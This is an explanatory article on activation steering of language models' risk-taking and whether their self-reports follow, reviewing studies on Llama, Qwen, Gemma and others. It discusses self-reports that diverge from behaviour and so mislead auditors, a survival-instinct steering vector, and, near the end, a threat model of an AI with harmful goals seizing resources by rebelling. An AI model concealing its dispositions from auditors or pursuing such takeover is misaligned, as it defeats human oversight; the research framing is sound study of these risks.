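# Steering a language model's risk-taking, and whether its self-reports follow

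## What it means to steer a model's risk-taking

Steering a language model means changing the numbers inside it while it runs, so that its output shifts in a chosen direction. Suppose a researcher offers a model a 5% chance of winning $100 or a sure $5, and the model picks the $5. The researcher then adds a particular list of numbers to the model's internal state and repeats the offer, and the model picks the gamble. With the addition still in place, the researcher asks the model how cautious it is. The model may describe itself as less cautious than it would have without the addition, or it may give the same answer.

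In studies from 2025, researchers trained single vectors that changed a model's choices and its self-description together. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine kinds of added vector and found that most changed only one of the two.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, and it uses those probabilities to choose an answer such as "A" or "B".

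Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, keep a running sum for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. It starts as the token's original list of numbers, and each layer reads from it and adds its own output. An experimenter can therefore add a vector (a list of numbers of the same length) between two layers. Anything added to the sum stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. The stream holds from hundreds of numbers per token in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for many kinds of information side by side.

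### Adding a vector

The steering rule is one line:

h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and c is the dose, which scales the vector. A negative dose pushes the activation in the opposite direction. After the addition, the rest of the model's computation runs as usual. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activation on "Hate" from its activation on "Love" and added the difference while the model continued a sentence that began "I hate you because". The model wrote an insult without steering and a declaration of love with it.

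Two words differ in many ways besides the intended one, so a vector from a single pair is noisy. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair contained the same multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the answer letter that showed the wanted behaviour and once in the opposite letter. The steering vector is the difference in means:

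v = (mean activation over the positive examples) − (mean activation over the negative examples)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two halves of a pair share, and averaging usually removes accidental differences. In Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta, a vector for survival instinct raised the average probability of answers expressing that instinct from 0.35 to 0.63 at a dose of +1 and lowered it to 0.28 at −1. The method worked less well for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, where both doses slightly lowered the score. Researchers can also find v by optimisation, training its numbers until the output shifts as desired, and then add it in the same way.

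In an imaginary model with only two numbers per activation, the activations on two questions might be (2, 4) and (4, 0) for the risky answer, and (0, 2) and (2, 0) for the cautious answer. The risky mean is then (3, 2) and the cautious mean is (1, 1), so their difference is v = (2, 1). The differences for the two individual pairs are (2, 2) and (2, 0), and v is their average.

Now let a new question produce the activation h = (−3, 1), and let the rest of the model compute two scores from it:

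- 0.4 × first number + 0.2 × second number gives the log-odds of taking the gamble, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of taking it and the probability of refusing.
- 0.2 × first number − 0.4 × second number gives the log-odds of answering "yes" to "Are you a risk-taker?"

Both scores start at −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27%.

| Dose c | Activation after steering | Probability of taking the gamble | Probability of "yes, a risk-taker" |
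|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−7, −1) | 5% | 27% |
| 0 | (−3, 1) | 27% | 27% |
| +2 | (1, 3) | 73% | 27% |

The positive dose makes the gamble the likely choice and the negative dose makes it very unlikely. The self-description doesn't change under either dose, because the weights in the second score cancel the contribution of v: 0.2 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.

Steering has less tidy effects in real models, because their later layers do more than take weighted sums. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries written by thirteen models and found that doses beyond about 2 in either direction badly damaged the text. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, then repeated words at still higher doses. A change in output at a very high dose may therefore reflect a breakdown in the model more than an increase in risk-taking.

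The number 2 has meaning only in that set-up, because the size of the push depends on the length of v as well as on c. Turner and colleagues mostly kept c below 15. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, scaled their vectors to length 1 and used values of c as large as 900. Kocielnik and colleagues also started from vectors of length 1, but they measured the dose in standard deviations of the model's ordinary activations along the vector, which makes doses easier to compare between models and between vectors.

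### When two vectors are nearly unrelated

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for vectors that point opposite ways. The vectors' lengths don't affect the result, so (2, 1) and (4, 2) have a cosine of 1. The vector (2, 1) and the second score's weights (0.2, −0.4) have a cosine of 0 because the products, 0.4 and −0.4, cancel, as in the example.

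Near-orthogonal vectors have a cosine close to 0, so adding one to the residual stream adds almost nothing in the direction of the other. In two dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.64. In d dimensions the average is roughly √(2/(πd)), or about 0.02 for the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2-XL, an older model that Turner and colleagues steered. Unrelated vectors in such a model are therefore usually almost orthogonal, and a cosine of 0.2 between two steering vectors would be ten times the chance average. For this reason, Kocielnik and colleagues compare their cosines with those of random vectors. A small cosine also describes only the layer where it was measured, and later layers can still combine the two vectors' effects.

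### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes the text the model reads. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the stored numbers it uses on every run. Steering changes neither the text nor the weights, and its effect on new runs ends when the experimenter stops adding the vector.

Prompting and steering can have a stronger effect together than either has alone. On the survival-instinct questions, Panickssery and colleagues measured scores of 0.52 with an instruction to show the behaviour, 0.63 with the vector alone and 0.78 with both. Braun and colleagues found that steering was stronger than prompting in small models but about equal in larger ones, so greater strength is not a general reason to prefer steering.

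Steering also makes it easier to compare a model's self-reports with its choices. An instruction such as "be bold" may work differently in a questionnaire than in a gambling task, because the two are different texts. With steering, the experimenter can add the same vector during both, in separate sessions so that the model's answers in one cannot influence the other.

### What counts as taking more risk

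Zhu and colleagues gave the opening gamble to their models. Its expected value, the sum of each payoff times its probability, is 0.05 × $100 + 0.95 × $0 = $5. That equals the sure amount, so a preference between the two options reflects an attitude to risk. A risk-averse chooser prefers the sure $5, a risk-seeking chooser prefers the gamble, and a risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about expected value, is indifferent.

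Economists often ask instead for the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that someone finds as good as the gamble. For this gamble, a certainty equivalent of $3 indicates risk aversion, and one of $8 indicates risk-seeking.

A person's choice on one gamble doesn't show their general attitude to risk. People often gamble when a gain is unlikely but play safe when it is likely. For example, they may take a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. With losses, the pattern tends to reverse. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested four gambles, covering gains and losses at high and low probabilities. If a vector makes a model take the 5% gamble more often, it takes more tests to find out whether the vector changed the model's general attitude to risk or only that choice.

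### Choices, judgements and self-descriptions

A model can produce three kinds of answer about risk, and it is easy to run them together:

- A choice commits the model to an option in a task, such as the gamble or the sure $5.
- A risk judgement rates how dangerous something is, such as bungee jumping on a scale from 1 to 7.
- A self-description, or self-report, answers a question about the model's own dispositions, caution or goals.

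A mountaineer may rate climbing as very dangerous and climb anyway, so judging something dangerous does not determine whether a person does it. If steering makes a model take more gambles, the vector may have raised the model's tolerance for risk or made the gambles seem safer to it. Zhu and colleagues measured choices and risk judgements separately, and found that steering worked best on choices in late layers and on judgements in earlier ones. This is some evidence that choices and risk judgements are at least partly distinct inside the model.

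It can be hard to tell a choice from a self-report. For example, "How likely would you be to go skydiving?" mentions an action, but the answer is a self-report because the model commits to nothing by giving it.

Research on people makes a similar division. The 2025 review *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* distinguishes questions about a person's attitude to risk from measures of risky behaviour, which include behavioural tasks and counts of how often the person takes risks. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large 2017 study by Frey and colleagues, in which questionnaires agreed with one another but behavioural tasks correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other. A language model whose self-reports didn't match its choices would therefore resemble people in this respect.

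### Why a gap matters, and three accounts of it

Asking a model about its risk-taking with a questionnaire takes minutes, while a full set of behavioural tests for, say, a model that gives financial advice takes much longer. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that controlling a model is also simpler with one general instruction to be risk-averse, which is easier to write and check than a separate policy for every task. Both advantages depend on a single disposition underlying what the model reports and what it does. If a steering vector can make a model gamble more while its self-description stays cautious, an auditor who relies on the questionnaire will miss the change.

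Researchers had reason to doubt that a model's self-reports would follow its risk-taking before anyone tested this with steering. In a 2025 study by Han and colleagues, which Kocielnik and colleagues discuss, persona prompts changed what models reported about their self-regulation but did not change their risk-taking in a card game. Kocielnik and colleagues offer three possible explanations for such results.

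The model may compute its choices and its self-descriptions from separate internal representations. If so, a vector that changes one would leave the other unchanged, as in the table above.

A model may use the same representation of risk-taking when it rates itself in a questionnaire and when it chooses an action in a task. If so, a vector that changes this representation should change both the ratings and the actions, though perhaps by different amounts.

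The remaining explanation is that the gap is an artefact of how researchers ask the questions. A questionnaire item and a card game may put the model in internal states too different for its answers to be comparable. Steering partly addresses this because researchers add the same vector in both settings, but the vector can introduce its own artefact. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then reassigned the letters and kept the vectors fixed. A vector that carried the meaning "expected" should have favoured whichever letter now stood for it. Under one reassignment, steering moved the score towards the old letters by 3.00 and towards the intended meanings by −0.33, whereas both figures had been 4.63 under the original lettering. On a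 different dataset, of moral judgements, steering followed the meanings more than the letters. Similarly, a vector built from questions where A is always the gamble could raise the share of risky choices simply by favouring the letter A, and there would be no reason to expect that to change how the model describes itself.

Testing a single vector can't settle which of these accounts is correct. In the two-number model, the vector (2, 1) changes choices but not self-reports, while the vector (1, 0) changes both. At a dose of 5, (1, 0) raises the probability of taking the gamble from 27% to 73% and the probability of answering "yes, a risk-taker" from 27% to 50%. Two research groups could therefore study the same model, find different kinds of vector, and correctly report different effects on self-reports.

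## Measuring risky choices and self-described caution

Whether steering appears to change a model's risk-taking depends on both the vector and how researchers measure risk-taking. Kocielnik and colleagues used two gambling tasks to measure choices and two questionnaires to collect self-reports. Psychologists had developed all four tests for people. The researchers gave them to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B, which are chat models with seven or eight billion weights each.

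### Turning cards and pumping balloons

In the Columbia Card Task, a player has 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards. Each gain card adds a fixed number of points, while a loss card carries a large penalty and ends the round. People play either a "hot" version, where they turn one card at a time and see the result, or a "cold" version, where they say in advance how many cards they will turn. Models get the cold version. The prompt gives the number of loss cards and the sizes of the gain and loss, and the model answers with a number from 0 to 32.

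With one loss card in the deck, turning 8 cards carries a 25% chance of hitting it, and turning 16 carries a 50% chance. With three loss cards, the chances of hitting at least one are about 59% and 89%. Turning more cards therefore means accepting more risk, but a model can choose a high number because it miscalculates the odds rather than because it favors risk.

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the player pumps up a virtual balloon without knowing the odds that it will burst. Each pump adds a little money, and the player can stop and collect at any point, but a burst wipes out the money earned on that balloon. Psychologists usually score people by their average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. When a model takes the test, the prompt gives the reward per pump, and the model again chooses its number of pumps in advance, up to a maximum.

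If a vector raises both the number of cards and the number of pumps, its effect isn't limited to one task format. But both tasks record a single decision without feedback. They don't test whether a model learns from each burst, as people can when they play a series of balloons, or how an AI agent behaves when it makes many decisions in a row.

### Thirty risky activities and forty-four self-descriptions

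The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, lists 30 activities. The model rates how likely it would be to do each one, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 7 ("extremely likely"). The activities include betting a day's income at the horse races, bungee jumping off a tall bridge, riding a motorcycle without a helmet and speaking up about an unpopular issue at work. They cover ethical, financial, health, recreational and social risks, because people who take risks in one area often avoid them in another. The gambling items most resemble the two tasks.

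The 44-item Big Five Inventory is much less direct. It measures five broad personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). Every item completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who", for example with "is talkative" or "worries a lot", and the model rates it from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). No item mentions risk. To get a risk score from it, Kocielnik and colleagues used a profile that Nicholson and colleagues published in 2005. In that study, people who took more risks tended to be more open and extraverted, and less conscientious, agreeable and neurotic. The score follows those signs:

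risk score = openness + extraversion − conscientiousness − agreeableness − neuroticism

Suppose a model scores 2.0 on openness, 0.5 on extraversion, 2.5 on conscientiousness, 3.0 on agreeableness and −1.5 on neuroticism. Its risk score is 2.0 + 0.5 − 2.5 − 3.0 + 1.5 = −1.5. If steering made the model agree that it is lazy and disorganised, its conscientiousness score might fall to 0.5, which would raise its risk score to 0.5. A higher risk score on this questionnaire is therefore only indirect evidence that a model describes itself as a risk-taker.

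### From token probabilities to a score

Kocielnik and colleagues did not let the models write out their answers. They read the probability of every possible answer at the point where the model would give it, and then compared the two ends of the scale. For the card task the score is

log-odds = log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

With invented numbers, a model that considers only four answers might look like this:

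| Number of cards | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| **More than 16** | **0.12** | **0.30** |
| **Log-odds** | **−1.99** | **−0.85** |

Steering raised the log-odds by about 1.1. The most likely answer is still 5 cards, so a researcher who looked only at the top answer would see no change.

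The balloon task is scored the same way, with the cut at half the maximum number of pumps. On DOSPERT, each item's score compares ratings 5 to 7 with ratings 1 to 3 and leaves out the middle rating, "not sure". If a model gives the high ratings a total probability of 0.20 and the low ratings 0.60, the item's log-odds are log(0.20/0.60) = −1.10. Big Five scores compare ratings 4 and 5 with 1 and 2, and the researchers flip the sign for reversed items, such as "tends to be quiet" for extraversion.

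This method has no sampling noise, so repeating a measurement gives the same score. But it can miss changes that matter. If steering moved all of a model's probability from 5 cards to 15, the model would turn three times as many cards, but its log-odds would stay the same because both answers fall below the cutoff. The method can also make small changes look large. Raising the probability of a high answer from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, twice the rise in the table, yet the model would still choose a low number 99% of the time.

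### When the next token is not an answer

A log-odds score ignores any probability the model gives to text other than the valid answers, so Kocielnik and colleagues checked how much of the total probability the valid answers received. The median was above 99% for both questionnaires and 98% for the card task, but only 4% for the balloon task, where the models rarely reply with a bare number.

The score alone doesn't show this problem. If high answers have a probability of 0.294 and low answers 0.686, together they make up 98% of the probability, and the log-odds are −0.85. The log-odds are also −0.85 if high answers have a probability of 0.012 and low answers 0.028, which total only 4%. The other 96% then belongs to replies that begin some other way, perhaps with an explanation or a refusal, and those replies might end in quite different numbers.

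A 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, which Kocielnik and colleagues cite, found that in instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions), the probabilities of the first token often disagreed with the answer the model went on to write. On the balloon task, the valid share stayed at about 4% as the dose changed, so it is still reasonable to compare one vector with another. It is much less safe to conclude that a steered model would write a higher number of pumps. An effect that appears only on the balloon task deserves less trust than one that also appears on the cards.

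### What self-reports predict in people

A 2017 study by Frey and colleagues found that even people's self-reports are poor predictors of their behaviour in risk tasks. The tasks may be part of the problem, since they correlated with each other no better than with the questionnaires. If two gambling games rank the same people differently, no questionnaire can predict both rankings well.

How closely self-reports match behaviour also depends on the kind of question. Researchers measure the match with a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two measures have no linear relation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above about 0.20, while questions about a person's intention to do one particular thing reach about 0.47.

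### What prompting studies found in models

Researchers first looked for the gap in models by varying prompts. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals). It also played the card task and took tests of social bias, honesty and sycophancy. They collected 27 responses per item, three for each combination of three system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and three levels of randomness.

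About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of its links were in that direction, and it was the only model clearly above chance.

The researchers then used three styles of prompt to instruct the models to play a highly self-regulated character. They tested whether they could tell from the models' answers which runs had included the character. Self-reported self-regulation distinguished those runs under every style, with regression coefficients between 2.2 and 2.9. The coefficients for card-task choices ranged from −0.14 to 0.20, and none differed reliably from zero. This is good evidence that a persona prompt can change self-reports without changing choices. It is weaker evidence about caution, because the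 prompts described self-control, and a self-controlled person need not be cautious.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues tested whether the wrong questionnaire had caused the gap between self-report and behaviour. They replaced questions about broad traits with questions about the exact behaviour being tested, such as whether the model intended to turn cards carefully in this game. They ran 11 models on four tasks, giving the questionnaire and the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones. For each model, they varied the system prompt and sampling settings over 54 conditions and correlated self-report with behaviour across those conditions.

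The table shows correlations averaged across models. The self-report is stated intention, except for honesty, where it is attitude. The last two columns show how consistent each measure was when the researchers moved from one conversation to two.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Self-report with itself | Behaviour with itself |
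|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card task | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The Big Five traits barely predicted sycophancy, honesty or choices in the card task, even within a single conversation. Their best average correlations were 0.06 to 0.07.

On sycophancy, the more specific questions predicted behaviour only while the model's answers to them were still in the conversation, apparently because the models followed what they had just written. On implicit bias, the models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers, whether the questionnaire and the test were in the same conversation or separate ones.

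The card task result is less clear. Its correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.12, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −0.06 to 0.26, so there may have been no drop. The later steering study says this link does not hold when the two measures come from separate conversations, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Both measures were also noisy. If the last two columns are treated as rough estimates of reliability, the highest correlation to expect between separate conversations is about √(0.23 × 0.41) ≈ 0.31. Compared with that maximum, 0.12 is weak but not negligible.

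Correlations also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. When all tasks were pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. The correlation for Qwen 235B, which had done best in the 2025 study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models 30 different characters to play usually made their self-reports steadier, but didn't restore the correlation in any model that had lost it.

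### The objection that the profiles are artefacts

All these studies assume that a questionnaire score reflects more about a model than how it tends to answer questionnaires. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) dispute that assumption in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 instruction-tuned models personality and risk-preference measures, including behavioural tasks, and compared the results with large human samples. They concluded that response bias drives the models' answers more than any trait does.

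Meyer and colleagues' main evidence concerns reliability, the degree to which a questionnaire's items agree with one another. Suppose some models tend to choose high numbers regardless of the question. If a high number always indicates risk-taking, those models will look like risk-takers on every item, and the questionnaire will seem very reliable. If half the items are reversed, the same bias will make a model look bold on one half and cautious on the other. The researchers found that the share of items on which trait and bias push answers in opposite directions almost entirely predicts a measure's apparent reliability.

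This is a serious problem for DOSPERT, which has no reversed items. A habit that added 1 to the log-odds of a high rating on every item would add exactly 1 to the DOSPERT score. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that a general tendency to agree cancels out in the Big Five Inventory because 16 of its 44 items are reversed. It mostly does, but only 2 of the 10 openness items are reversed, and by the item counts the same habit would still raise the combined risk score by about 0.38.

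In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern about how easily a reader can see what a questionnaire item measures. They compared models' questionnaire profiles with the probabilities the models assign to generated text expressing the same traits and values. DOSPERT items make what they measure very obvious, so a model trained to appear responsible can rate gambling and unprotected sex as unlikely regardless of what it would do in a task.

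The use of questionnaires written for humans is probably only part of the reason that models' self-reports don't match their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) introduced 300 new items about things that language models do, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested detail. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their self-reports still failed to match their behaviour, except on verbosity.

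*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that repeated questionnaires produced stable differences between models, although it was harder to recognise a model from its answers in another language. These differences show that the answers aren't arbitrary. They don't answer Meyer and colleagues' objection, because a preference for high numbers can also be stable and differ from model to model.

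### How the format changes a self-description

A model's self-descriptions can change even when the question and the weights stay the same. Chat models normally receive text inside a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight instruction-tuned models about themselves with and without the template. With it, 53% of the replies contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", and 1% described feelings or experiences. Without it, the figures were 36% and 15%. All eight models changed in the same direction.

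Maczan's result means that studies of self-report need to keep the template constant, or they may mistake a difference in format for a difference in disposition. It doesn't show that DOSPERT ratings would change by a similar amount, because Maczan used another language model to classify free-text replies and did not ask for ratings.

Asking a model about its internal state also changes that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built probes, or directions in the activations, to measure happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. After each turn of a conversation, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9. The rating question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next turn, and a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. Where ratings and readings were clearly related,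 the reading taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for the reading taken afterwards. A rating may therefore reflect the model's state while it answers more than its state beforehand.

### What steering can and cannot answer

Adding the same vector during the questionnaire and the task removes one source of doubt in the prompting studies, but Martorell and Bianchi's results suggest that the model's internal states on a DOSPERT item and in a card game could differ widely even before the vector is added.

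Response bias is a bigger worry when a vector changes both the model's choices and its self-reports than when it changes only one. A riskier answer is a larger number on the card task, the balloon task and DOSPERT, so a vector that made the model favour large numbers would raise all three scores and look like a general taste for risk. This bias can't easily explain a vector that raises the number of cards but not the DOSPERT ratings, or one that raises the ratings but not the number of cards. Kocielnik and colleagues found vectors of both kinds, so a bias toward large numbers is unlikely to account for their main result.

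Steering cannot show that a questionnaire measures a disposition. If a vector raises DOSPERT ratings, it may have changed how the model represents its own caution or only how it uses a seven-point scale. Researchers could test this by reversing the scale so that 1 means "extremely likely", much as Gao and colleagues reassigned their answer letters, and checking whether the steered ratings move down.

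Steering effects need to be compared with the effects of several random vectors, not just one. Maczan also steered three of the models with a vector for disclaimers and used a random vector of the same length as a control. The random vector had little effect on Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points. Kocielnik and colleagues used eight random directions for each model and compared every steering effect with the spread of effects from those eight.

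## Steering choices between gambles

Zhu and colleagues studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google chat model with nine billion weights. They built steering vectors from its choices between gambles, then added the vectors while it faced new gambles, judged real-world risks and completed sentences. Two of their three vectors made it gamble more at positive doses and less at negative ones. Studies of other models with other vectors found weaker effects or none.

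### From 3,000 choices to a map of preferences

In each trial, Gemma chose between two gambles. Every gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities differed. The researchers kept the gamble that Gemma chose, replaced the other with a randomly generated one, shuffled the order and asked again. The prompt never mentioned earlier choices. The researchers repeated this for 3,000 choices.

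This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Here the distribution π describes how strongly Gemma prefers each gamble. If Gemma currently holds gamble z and the new offer is z′, the method assumes that it switches with probability

A(z′, z) = π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

This is the Barker acceptance rule. If Gemma's preference for z′ is three times its preference for z, it switches from z to z′ 75% of the time and from z′ to z 25% of the time. If these were the only two gambles, Gemma would end up holding z′ in three quarters of the trials and z in one quarter, because switches in the two directions would then be equally frequent (1/4 × 3/4 = 3/4 × 1/4). The same balance holds for every pair when there are many gambles, so the share of trials spent near a gamble estimates how much Gemma prefers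 it. The researchers smoothed these shares into a map of Gemma's preferences.

The map is reliable only if the assumption behind it holds. If Gemma always took the gamble with the higher expected value, it would move towards a near-certain $100 and stay there, and the map would show almost nothing about the other gambles.

### From the map to a vector

Next, the researchers showed Gemma one gamble at a time and asked for a single word expressing how much it appealed. They recorded the activations and used Lasso regression to predict each gamble's value on the map from them. In its general form, Lasso chooses the weights w that minimise

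Σᵢ (π(zᵢ) − b − w·hᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here hᵢ is the activation on gamble zᵢ, b is a constant, and λ controls how strongly large weights are penalised. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps keep the regression from fitting noise when each activation contains thousands of numbers. Zhu and colleagues set λ to 10, then scaled w to length 1 and used it as the steering vector.

The vector points in the direction Gemma's activations change as a gamble becomes more attractive to it, so it partly reflects the gamble's average payoff and not only a taste for risk. For example, a certain $100 involves no risk, but any sensible chooser would rank it above every other gamble on the map. The own-choice directions that Kocielnik and colleagues later took from the card and balloon tasks avoid some of this problem because they contrast riskier choices with more cautious ones.

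### Two rival vectors

Zhu and colleagues compared this sampling vector with two others. For the certainty-equivalent vector, they kept the same gambles and activations but replaced the map with prices. The prompt gave Gemma $100 in capital and asked for the most it would pay to play each gamble. That price, which serves as the gamble's certainty equivalent, also measures attractiveness, so this vector shares the sampling vector's weakness.

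If both methods measured the same preferences, they should have produced similar vectors. The vectors were moderately similar near the end of the model, where the correlation between their entries was 0.64 at layer 41, but not near the beginning, where it was 0.04 at layer 10 and −0.63 at layer 1.

The researchers built the word vector without using any choices between gambles. They took Gemma's activations on 20 risk words, such as "danger" and "gamble", and 19 safety words, such as "certainty" and "caution", and used the difference between the two averages. Most of the risk words name hazards ("threat", "accident", "peril") rather than a willingness to face them. This makes the word vector a weak comparison, and its results provide little evidence about contrastive vectors built from matched questions, like those of Panickssery and colleagues.

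### Results on four gambles

The test used four choices between a gamble and a sure amount. The last column shows the usual pattern in people.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Expected value of the gamble | What people tend to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | $3,200 | Sure amount |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | $5 | Gamble |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | −$3,200 | Gamble |
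| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | −$5 | Sure amount |

The researchers added each vector at every token, with doses from −900 to +900, and read the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". They summarised the effect as

steerability = ¼ Σᵢ (p₊(zᵢ) − p₋(zᵢ))

where p₊(zᵢ) is the probability of taking gamble i at a positive dose and p₋(zᵢ) is the probability at the equally large negative dose. If a vector moved this probability from 0.2 at −900 to 0.8 at +900 on all four gambles, its steerability would be 0.6. If it did so for gains but had the reverse effect for losses, its steerability would be 0, although it had changed every choice.

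Steerability was highest at layer 39 for the sampling and certainty-equivalent vectors and at layer 41 for the word vector, both close to the model's output. At those layers, the sampling and certainty-equivalent vectors moved Gemma's choices in the intended direction at both positive and negative doses. The word vector had little effect.

This pattern of results is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost any vector, even a random one, that makes "A" more likely at a positive dose will make it less likely at a negative one. The researchers also chose the best layer using the same four gambles on which they reported the results, and a random vector tried at some forty layers would very probably raise gambling at one of them. The evidence would be stronger if the sampling vector did much better than random vectors given the same doses and the same choice of layer, but Zhu and colleagues report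 no such comparison. The word vector partly fills that gap, since it had the same length, doses and choice of layer and still had little effect, but it is only one vector.

A vector added at layer 39 may act on the answer letter, as some of Gao and colleagues' vectors did, because few layers remain in which the model could work out which letter goes with the gamble. The test prompt that Zhu and colleagues print makes the gamble option A and the sure $5 option B, and they don't describe swapping the two. Swapping them would settle the question with little extra work.

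The choice results also come from a single model. When the researchers repeated the test on the smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, it took every gamble with 100% probability before any steering, and none of the vectors changed that. In the abstract of the later conference version, Zhu and colleagues make the same claims for the method and mention no additional models or controls.

### Judging 150 real events

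Zhu and colleagues also had Gemma rate 150 real-world events, such as bungee jumping, betting at the horse races and passing off someone else's work as one's own, from 1 (not at all risky) to 7 (extremely risky). Steering these ratings worked best at layer 2 with the word vector, layer 8 with the sampling vector and layer 28 with the certainty-equivalent vector. All three layers come before layer 39, and the researchers compare this order with human psychology, where perception comes before decision. But the layers are too spread out to identify one place where Gemma judges risk.

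The sampling vector changed ratings more than the other two vectors at both positive and negative doses. The word vector outperformed the certainty-equivalent vector at negative doses, and in the smaller Gemma model it did so at positive doses too. These results contradict the claim in the paper's summary that both vectors derived from the model's preferences consistently outperformed the word vector.

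These ratings are risk judgements rather than self-reports. Zhu and colleagues asked only how risky bungee jumping is, whereas DOSPERT asks how likely the model would be to do it. The study therefore does not show whether a vector that changes Gemma's gambling also changes how it describes its own caution.

For the last test, the researchers gave Gemma sentence openings such as "I think cheating on an exam" and steered the final layer while it wrote the rest. With the sampling vector at +900, it called stealing a cable connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts, and at −900 it called the same act "not ethical". On motorcycling, it wrote about enjoying the wind in its hair at +900 and warned that riding "is not for everyone" at −900. But some completions went against the intended direction, as when Gemma, under the certainty-equivalent vector, described motorcycling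 as "absolutely amazing" when steered toward risk aversion and mentioned the dangers when steered toward risk-seeking. The researchers presented the completions as examples and word clouds without scoring them, so they don't show how large the effect is.

### Caution at very high stakes

The largest possible loss in Zhu and colleagues' gambles was $4,000. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) asked whether caution learned on small gambles would hold at enormous stakes. They asked this for safety reasons. A risk-averse AI system with harmful goals might prefer a likely, modest payment for cooperating with people to a small chance of seizing vast resources by rebelling. Developers can only afford to train such a system on small gambles, so the caution would have to carry over to much larger ones.

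The target was a specific degree of caution called constant absolute risk aversion, under which a chooser's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much money it already has. In a follow-up study, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the formulas for the utility of an amount x and the certainty equivalent of a gamble X:

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

CE(X) = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)]

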